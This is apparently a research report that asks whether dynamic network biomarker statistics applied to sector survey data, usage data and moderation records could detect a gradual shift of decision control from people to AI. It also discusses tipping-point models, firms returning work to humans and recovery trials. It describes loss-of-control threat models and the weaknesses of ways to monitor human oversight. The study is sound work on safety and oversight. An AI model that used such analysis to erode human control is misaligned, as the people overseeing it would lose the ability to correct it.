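They explain that random disturbances push people over the boundary between the two states while the skilled state is still stable, which is called noise-induced tipping. Even so, the variance of delegation near the skilled state would slightly more than triple between K = 0.5 and K = 0.85, so a large data set might show the increase.

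The starting point probably also matters. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI system with a capability of 0.85 already outperforms them, and delegation rises from the first step. When Park and colleagues started with a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, skill stayed high for every K below 1.

#### What the numbers rest on

The 0.85 figure comes from assumptions, not from observed collapses of skill. Park and colleagues fitted the rates of forgetting to published studies. In one, students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower on exams without it. In another, the rate at which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in the bowel fell by 21% after 12 weeks of working with AI. But they fitted each rate to a single result by adjusting a single number, so the fit could not have failed. They chose the strength of social pressure, the size of the disturbances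 and the starting skill themselves.

Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries and explained 95% of the variation. They replaced delegation with each country's internet use, so they tested only the skill equation. With delegation set from outside, that equation has a single stable state and no tipping point. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis".

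The paper's claim that the loss of skill is practically irreversible is weaker than it looks. According to the supplement, people who had lost all of it and then stopped using AI would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half, but solving the equation with the paper's values gives about 90 steps. In the model, people could relearn fairly quickly, but they have no reason to stop delegating while AI remains better than they are.

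### Where other models put the tipping point

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar loop with a different kind of tipping point. The learner delegates more whenever AI produces better work than the learner does alone. The skilled state stays stable for any imperfect AI system, but fewer starting points lead to it as AI improves. With the default settings, when the learner and the AI system both have a skill of 0.5, the learner becomes fully dependent if it starts by delegating more than a third of all tasks. When both have a skill of 0.9, the threshold is about 5%.

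Each person therefore has a different tipping point, so an average over thousands of people could decline smoothly even if every one of them changed abruptly.

Monitoring skill would not help much in this model, because small losses of skill always recover slowly. Even without delegation, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 10 time units to halve, and a shortfall of 0.01 takes about 100, however good the AI system is. Delegation is the better variable to watch, because near the skilled state a small rise in it fades 25 times more slowly when AI skill is 0.9 than when it is 0.5.

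*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a threshold like the lake's. As AI assistance increases, the stable skilled state and the unstable boundary below it move together, meet and disappear. Recovery from small disturbances should slow down before such a threshold.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) reviews an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who learn something for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. In the model, this shared knowledge can collapse only if people respond to AI answers by cutting back their own learning effort strongly enough. One of the review's objections is that nobody has measured how strongly people cut back.

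### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, because every feedback in them makes the problem worse. Jedlička argues they leave out protest, political conflict and differences between countries. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently. Jedlička therefore expects paths that branch, reverse or jump, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself set off an upheaval.

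This objection matters for detection because if nobody resisted, there would be no recovery to slow down and a DNB search would have nothing to find. If people do resist, a monitor would have to measure their resistance, perhaps as the time a firm or court takes to reverse a bad handover.

Jedlička somewhat overstates the case. Kulveit and colleagues do describe forces that have restrained institutions, such as strikes, elections and the threat of revolt, but expect AI to weaken them. Jedlička also relies on historical analogies without estimating how strong resistance would be, and acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

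### Four forms the shift could take

The models and the critique suggest four possibilities, which could also occur together.

| Form | How it could happen | What a DNB search would show |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth drift | Offices hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible local reason | Nothing, because no state loses its stability |
| Threshold with feedback | People practise less and delegate more until they stop taking work back | Possibly a leading group, if conditions change slowly and the noise is small |
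| Steps | A new AI model or a law moves many functions at once | Probably nothing before the step |
| Change too fast for recovery | Functions move before people can retrain or institutions can respond | Little, since recovery can look normal until the end |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the shift to AI control as a gradual build-up of local and often rational delegations. Simple averages, such as the share of decisions people still make, would track this drift better than fluctuations would. If control shifts in sudden steps, a calendar of model releases and new laws might be more useful than any statistic.

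The clearest evidence so far is for K rising in steps. Park and colleagues estimated K by dividing AI scores on four tests by the scores of human experts. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-4 scored 0.86, and they date both to March 2023. In their plain equations, this jump cuts the recovery rate from 0.43γ to 0.14γ, with no intermediate values for a monitor to track. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached 0.96 on a scale that stops at 1. But test scores are only a rough guide to how much work people hand over to AI, and firms may adopt a new model gradually.

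### Firms that returned work to people

Some firms have taken work back from AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began hiring human customer service staff again in 2025, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026), and its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too much on a chatbot. Ford reported in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality tools fell short. Ford still credits AI with part of its quality gains, so the engineers work alongside the tools.

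It is unclear how common such reversals are. Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, implies that employers are asking back nearly 20% of the US workers whom AI replaced. But SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) gives the figure as 19.1% of all American respondents in a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Across the whole US workforce, that would be about 30 million people. Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI job cuts in the tens of thousands, so the survey can't be a reliable measure.

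TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* mentions studies in which about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI either rehired some or regretted the decision.

The reversals show that there is still some pressure to take work back from AI. But the firms in these reports mostly acted because AI did the job badly or lacked human judgement. As AI improves, they will have less reason to reverse a decision, just as recovery weakens in Park and colleagues' model when K rises. A falling rate of reversals could therefore mean that firms are losing the ability to take work back, or only that they are making fewer mistakes.

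### What happens when AI goes down

AI outages are the nearest thing to a small push on the system. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched a registry of AI outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its normal level. It was at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as before.

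Developers thus seem to depend on AI to write these programs but not to run them. The rebound is not evidence that people can take the work back, because they may have just waited for the service to return. The estimate is also an average over 22 months, so it can't show whether recovery is slowing.

Other evidence suggests that people keep some of their abilities. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an analysis that found no significant overall change in Italian software developers' output when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Developers relied much less on AI then, so the result may no longer hold.

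Outages can also hit several providers together. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026, and that US users filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone. Such an outage would be a common shock to every sector that uses these systems and could produce a false leading group.

Change too fast for recovery is harder to rule out than the few documented cases might suggest. Ford hired and promoted engineers over about three years, according to SmarterArticles. Park and colleagues' measure of AI capability rose from 0.57 to 0.96 in about two years, from March 2023 to April 2025. If a company corrects its mistakes at Ford's pace, AI could change several times before the company finishes.

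## Could sector data show which sectors lead such a shift?

Sector data can't yet show which sectors lead such a shift. Every two weeks, official surveys count the firms in each sector that use AI, but no data series records how much control people keep. Better data alone would not be enough, because a new AI model that changes work in only two sectors can produce the complete DNB pattern without any loss of stability. An analyst would need separate evidence to rule that out. Simpler measurements would also answer many of the same questions.

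### What the test would need to measure

In a DNM search, each variable would represent a sector or function, such as insurance claims, bank lending, medical diagnosis or criminal sentencing. For each, the analyst needs a number that tracks human control and is recorded repeatedly in the same way. The obvious candidates are the share of decisions people make, the share of AI decisions they review and the share they reverse.

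Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a week. Staff decide 400 and an AI system decides 600. Staff check 150 of the AI system's decisions and reverse 30. Staff therefore make 40% of all decisions, and they review 25% and reverse 5% of the AI system's 600 decisions.

If reversals later fall from 30 to 10, either the AI system is making fewer mistakes or staff are noticing fewer of them. A random audit can show which. For example, independent experts recheck a sample of the AI decisions and estimate that 60 of the 600 are wrong. Staff who reverse 30 are then catching half of the errors. If the estimate is 20 errors when reversals have fallen to 10, staff still catch half, and only the AI system has changed. If the estimate is still 60, they catch a sixth. This catch rate is probably the best measure of control, because it depends on what people can still do.

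Records of human approval are less reliable, since approval can become a formality. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. A firm in that position could record a human approval for every decision even if nobody had read most of them.

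With such a measure, the test would run as follows:

1. Fix the list of sectors, the measure and the alarm threshold in advance.
2. Record the measure every week for several years.
3. Subtract slow trends, seasonal patterns and the effects of known events.
4. Calculate the composite index over a moving window for every group of two to five sectors.
5. Shuffle blocks of several weeks, keeping the sectors together, and repeat the search to see how high the best index gets by chance.
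6. Check whether the best group also recovers more slowly from disturbances.

Twenty sectors form 21,679 groups of two to five, so a computer can check them all. Analysts would not need the filters and clustering that gene studies require, so they would avoid many arbitrary choices. The fifth step still matters, because the best of 21,679 groups will look impressive even in random data.

### Official surveys count users

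The best official series is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three surveys of AI adoption and found this one the most frequent. Each round goes to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million firms in the sample, so each firm answers once every 12 weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

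The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data* (2022) gives results by sector, subsector, state, state and sector combined, and the 25 largest metropolitan areas. The industry classification it uses has 20 sectors and 99 subsectors. The survey excludes farms, and because it covers only businesses, it also excludes courts, ministries and armies.

In early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail and 19.8% nationally, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the national figure reaching 24.6% by the period ending 4 October, when the figure for health care was 27.6%.

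Two changes to the survey's wording split the series into three parts. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the survey replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and more firms then answered that they didn't know whether they used it (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026).

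An analyst who ignored the first change would find a strong signal. If the readings of two unrelated sectors normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and both jump by 8 points halfway through the window, their standard deviations rise to about 4 points and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.94. If a new wording confuses firms in some sectors more than in others, it could produce a false leading group.

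Measured fluctuations also grow simply because more firms use AI. If 2,000 firms in a sector answer, the typical sampling error is 0.67 percentage points when 10% of firms use AI and 1.10 when 40% do. The first DNB criterion would then seem to hold even though only the average had changed. Sampling errors in different sectors are unrelated, so they don't produce the high correlation inside the group that the second criterion requires.

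#### How far use is from control

A firm counts as an AI user if it reports using AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and January 2026. In that period 18% of firms used AI, and the paper reports that 66% of those firms used it only to help people with their tasks. So at most about 6% of all firms used AI to do more than assist. 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

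Even those 6% of firms may check everything the AI does and be able to stop using it at any time, so the share that has lost control of a function is smaller, by an unknown amount.

The result also depends on who answers the survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of their firms used AI. Larger firms use AI more, so a different mix of firms may explain part of the gap. The executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

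Proverbio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in their work on beehives. Their analysis suggests that a single bee's health could collapse abruptly, but nobody can track that health over time because any reliable measurement kills the bee. Human control is easier to observe, but someone has to set up the audits first.

### Usage data and moderation records

AI companies can see what people delegate to AI as well as whether they use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An analyst could therefore conclude that people were giving up control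 or taking more of it, depending on whether they measured approvals or interruptions.

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Habits may therefore change more gradually than AI capability does, which would make the method somewhat more suitable than it would seem from test scores alone. The length fell a little after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so a change in who uses the tool can also affect the measure.

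The same study estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. A search across sectors would therefore have one well-measured sector and many with little data. Claude also made the classifications, and the study had limited information about any human checks in customers' own systems.

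Anthropic has changed the methods of its reports on the wider economy over time. In Anthropic's *Economic Index*, the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. The next report (Anthropic, 2026) found a broad shift back toward collaborating with the AI. Each report sampled a single week, so it is hard to tell a trend from a short-term fluctuation.

By June 2026 Anthropic was sampling conversations every day and publishing results by month. It now also scores how much each conversation leaves to the AI's judgement, from 1 to 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code conversations score 0.37 points higher on average than those in the company's chat products, and about two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion in chat and a single instruction in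 Claude Code. If many marketing firms switched products in the same month, their sector's score would jump.

The closest thing to a public record of whether people or machines make decisions covers only content moderation. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must report each decision to remove or restrict content and state whether it was automated. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* records 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms in 180 days, 43% of them fully automated.

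It also comes close to measuring reversals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. At the current rate of reporting, that is roughly one appeal for every 90 decisions. The law doesn't allow platforms to decide these appeals by automated means alone, so the reversal rate gives some information about human control, though only for decisions that somebody contested.

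But platforms fill in the records themselves. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited 630 million entries from the eight largest social networks for the second half of 2025:

- TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated.
- X marked almost none as automated, although it acted nearly instantly.
- Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, while their separate summary reports describe extensive automated moderation.

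A comparison of automation across these platforms would mostly show differences in how they fill in the form. Several also stopped reporting for days or weeks at a time. Facebook and Instagram, which seem to share a reporting system, both submitted nothing for two days at the end of July and then caught up on 1 August. In a search with platforms as variables, Facebook's and Instagram's reported decision counts would fluctuate widely and together because of a technical fault.

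### How the data compare with earlier studies

| Study or source | Variables | Readings behind each estimate | What a reading measures | Transitions in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obese mice | 24,217 genes | 4 or 5 mice | Gene activity | 1 suspected |
| Tokyo Stock Exchange | 186 participants | 150 minutes | Trading behaviour | 5 turbulent days |
| US business survey | About 20 sectors | 12 two-week periods | Whether firms use AI | None known |
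| EU moderation records | 367 platforms | Up to 180 days | Whether a decision was automated | None known |

The survey has 24 readings with the same wording, from November 2025 to early October 2026, so comparing the first half with the second leaves 12 readings in each. The typical error in a standard deviation is then 21%, better than in the mice but much worse than the 6% on the Tokyo exchange. With 12 readings, two unrelated series have an average absolute correlation of 0.25, so an analyst could not detect a fall in outside correlation much below that level.

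Waiting for more data only partly helps. Cutting the error to 10% takes about 51 readings, or two years of surveys, so comparing two such periods takes four years. By Park and colleagues' measure, AI capability rose nearly to the top of its scale in about two years, so conditions would change more within each window than the method allows.

The moderation records contain daily readings from hundreds of platforms, nearly as much data as the Tokyo study, but the readings are hard to interpret.

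### A false alarm from two sectors

Suppose the ideal measure existed, and each sector's level of human control, after subtracting trends, were the sum of a factor that all sectors share and a part of its own. Both components have a variance of 1 and don't depend on their past values. A sector's variance is then 2, its standard deviation is 1.41, and any two sectors have a correlation of 0.5, since half of their variance is shared.

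Now a series of new AI models affects only sectors A and B, perhaps software and customer service. People hand over more work for a while after each release and take some back after each disappointment. This adds the same fluctuation to both sectors, with a variance that rises from 0 to 8. A and B then each have a variance of 10 and share 9 of it, so their correlation is 9/10. Their covariance with any other sector is still 1, so their correlation with it falls to 1/√(10 × 2), or about 0.22.

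| | Standard deviation of A and B | Correlation of A and B | Correlation with other sectors | Index | Autocorrelation of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Common shock, new each time | 3.16 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Common shock with lasting effects | 3.16 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 12.7 | 0.64 |
| Real loss of stability | 3.16 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 12.7 | 0.75 |

The second row meets all three criteria, and the index is nine times its starting value. But every sector returns to normal as quickly as before, and the signal would vanish if the releases stopped.

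A shock to every sector is less misleading, because the outside correlation would also rise to 0.9 and the index would only go from 1.4 to 3.2. Shocks that reach only some sectors are more misleading, and they are common. In the United States, for instance, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as frequent on 14 April 2026, just before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An accounting sector and a payroll sector would have moved together that week because of the deadline.

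Ordinary growth has a similar effect if the analyst doesn't subtract it. AI use in health care rose by 9.5 points between November 2025 and early October 2026. Two unrelated sectors that grew at this rate, each with a random error of 1 point, would have a correlation of 0.67 over 12 readings.

### Telling a shock from a loss of stability

The last row of the table shows a real slow mode shared by A and B. It receives new disturbances with a variance of 1 and keeps 93.5% of any deviation from one reading to the next, so its variance is also 8. The index is the same as for the shock, and only the autocorrelation differs.

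Autocorrelation distinguishes the slow mode, which has a value of 0.75, from shocks that are new at each reading, which have a value of 0. With 24 readings, the typical error in an autocorrelation near zero is about 0.2, so this difference would be visible. But the effects of a new model last longer than two weeks, since firms use it until a better one arrives. If 80% of each shock carries over to the next reading, the autocorrelation is 0.64, and no realistic record would distinguish that from 0.75.

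Recovery from a disturbance of known size is better evidence than any statistic of this kind. In the slow case, half of the disturbance remains after about ten readings, or five months of two-weekly surveys, whereas after a common shock, sectors recover at their old speed. AI outages are of little use for this in existing series, because an eight-hour outage covers about 2% of a two-week survey period, and an AI company's own records don't show what its customers did while its service was down.

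Firms or public agencies could create the disturbances themselves. For example, an agency might switch off its AI tools for one day each quarter in randomly chosen offices, then record how much work they complete and how long the backlog lasts. It could also do the opposite and let the AI system decide one type of case for a month in randomly chosen offices, then let staff choose whether to take that work back. Close to the resting state, disturbances in both directions should fade at the same rate. If staff return to AI quickly after the outage but take work back only slowly after the trial handover, the linear approximation has failed and the index means little.

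The third check is each sector's exposure to AI providers, measured separately from control. Before the search, the analyst could record how much each sector depends on each provider, perhaps using contracts or Anthropic's measure of the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. A new model should affect sectors on its release date and in proportion to their exposure, so the analyst can estimate that effect and subtract it.

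The correction has to be accurate. If it removes only three quarters of the shock's variance in the example, the index is still 4.2, three times its starting value. It could also remove too much, because heavy use of one provider might be what weakens people's ability to take work back. Subtracting its effects would then hide a real warning.

### What a true signal would mean

If a group of sectors passed these checks, deviations in those sectors would fade together and more slowly than elsewhere. Those sectors would respond first as stability declined, but they would not necessarily be the ones with the most AI.

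In a hypothetical sector P, AI makes 60% of the decisions, but staff correct unwanted handovers so fast that only half of a deviation remains at the next reading. In sector Q, AI makes 15% of the decisions and 95% of a deviation remains. With equal disturbances, the standard deviation is 1.15 in P and 3.20 in Q, so a biomarker search would point to Q, while a ranking by AI use would put P first. The information sector, which has the highest AI use in the survey, could be stable at that level.

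The sectors that drive the change may also be outside the group, just as the river was when the lake was the slow one. For example, investors could push hospitals and insurers toward delegation while the financial sector's own measure hardly moved.

### Simpler tools

| Tool | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AI use or human review | Where has most work moved? | Doesn't show whether people could take it back |
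| Lead-lag analysis | Which sectors change before others? | Confuses fast reaction with influence |
| Recovery trials | How quickly can people take work back? | Needs cooperation and costs working time |
| DNM search | Which sectors are losing stability together? | Needs long records and is easily fooled by common shocks |

If functions change smoothly, their levels are enough to show which sectors lead, and the survey already shows information and finance ahead of retail. Levels can also be competitive indicators when the theory of critical transitions does apply, as average temperature was in the beehives.

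Lead-lag analysis checks whether changes in one sector regularly come before changes in another. It suits step changes, which lack the warning signals a DNM search looks for. But 20 sectors form 380 ordered pairs, so testing delays of one to six readings takes 2,280 comparisons. About 114 of these would pass a 5% significance test even if no sector influenced any other.

Ito and colleagues ran a version of this test on the Tokyo traders before they built their group. For each trader, they marked the 20% of days with the largest rises in fluctuation and the 20% with the largest rises in market volatility, then tested whether the first set tended to precede the second by a fixed number of days. For some traders, the link was strongest when fluctuation rose one to five days before volatility. The best delay varied by trader, and for many the link appeared and disappeared as the delay changed.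 The traders had more than a year of daily values, several times as many readings as any sector has under one wording.

A sector can also lead without influencing the others. Software firms tend to try new models within days and hospitals perhaps within a year, so the software sector would shift first even if hospitals ignored it.

Recovery trials are the most direct test of whether people can still do the work. Their usefulness doesn't depend on finding a threshold, a slow mode or a leading group of variables. If an agency needed two days to clear the backlog last year and needs nine this year, it has a problem whether or not it is near a tipping point. A DNM search would be worth adding if many sectors ran such trials and someone wanted to know whether the sectors were weakening together.

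### One society and many smaller cases

Analysts usually identify the leading group from records of earlier transitions and then watch the same group for the next one. Ito and colleagues used data from four turbulent days to choose which traders to watch on a fifth. Society as a whole has never gone through a shift to AI control, so nobody has the records needed to identify the leading sectors, set an alarm threshold or count false alarms.

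Smaller units might supply the missing cases. US states are the easiest to try because the Census survey publishes results for every state, but those results are not independent, since businesses across the country use the same AI models, read the same news and follow the same federal rules. If every pair of states has a correlation of 0.5, as the sectors had in the example, an average over 50 states is only about as precise as an average over two independent ones.

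Finer divisions leave too few respondents in each group. Fifty states and 20 sectors make 1,000 combinations, with about 200 firms in each per survey round. Even if all of them answered, a result of 20% would have a typical error of 2.8 points, while AI use among all firms rose by only 7.3 points in almost a year.

Countries differ from one another more than sectors do. They have different laws and languages, and some may restrict AI while others encourage it, so their transitions might come at different times. But few countries have comparable data. Yotzov and colleagues asked the same questions in four countries, and Anthropic publishes usage data for more than 150, though only for its own products.

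Firms are the most promising cases because there are so many of them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* follows each firm for only a year and collects four or five answers from it. A dedicated study could follow 1,000 firms for several years with weekly audits and regular days without AI. The event to predict would be a firm's first failure to perform a given function on one of the days without AI. If 50 firms failed and the index had risen beforehand in 40 of them, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. The other 950 firms would supply the false-alarm rate that most studies of the method lack.

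Content moderation could be an easy sector to try first, since hundreds of platforms already report data on it. Researchers could look for platforms that switched from human to automated decisions and check whether appeals and reversals fluctuated more before the switch. They would first need the platforms to report automation consistently.

Results from firms might not carry over to a whole economy. Klarna could return to human customer service because other companies still employed people who knew the job. A firm can recover by hiring from outside as long as others keep training staff. If every firm in a sector stopped training, each might look able to recover, judging by its own records, until they all tried to hire at once.
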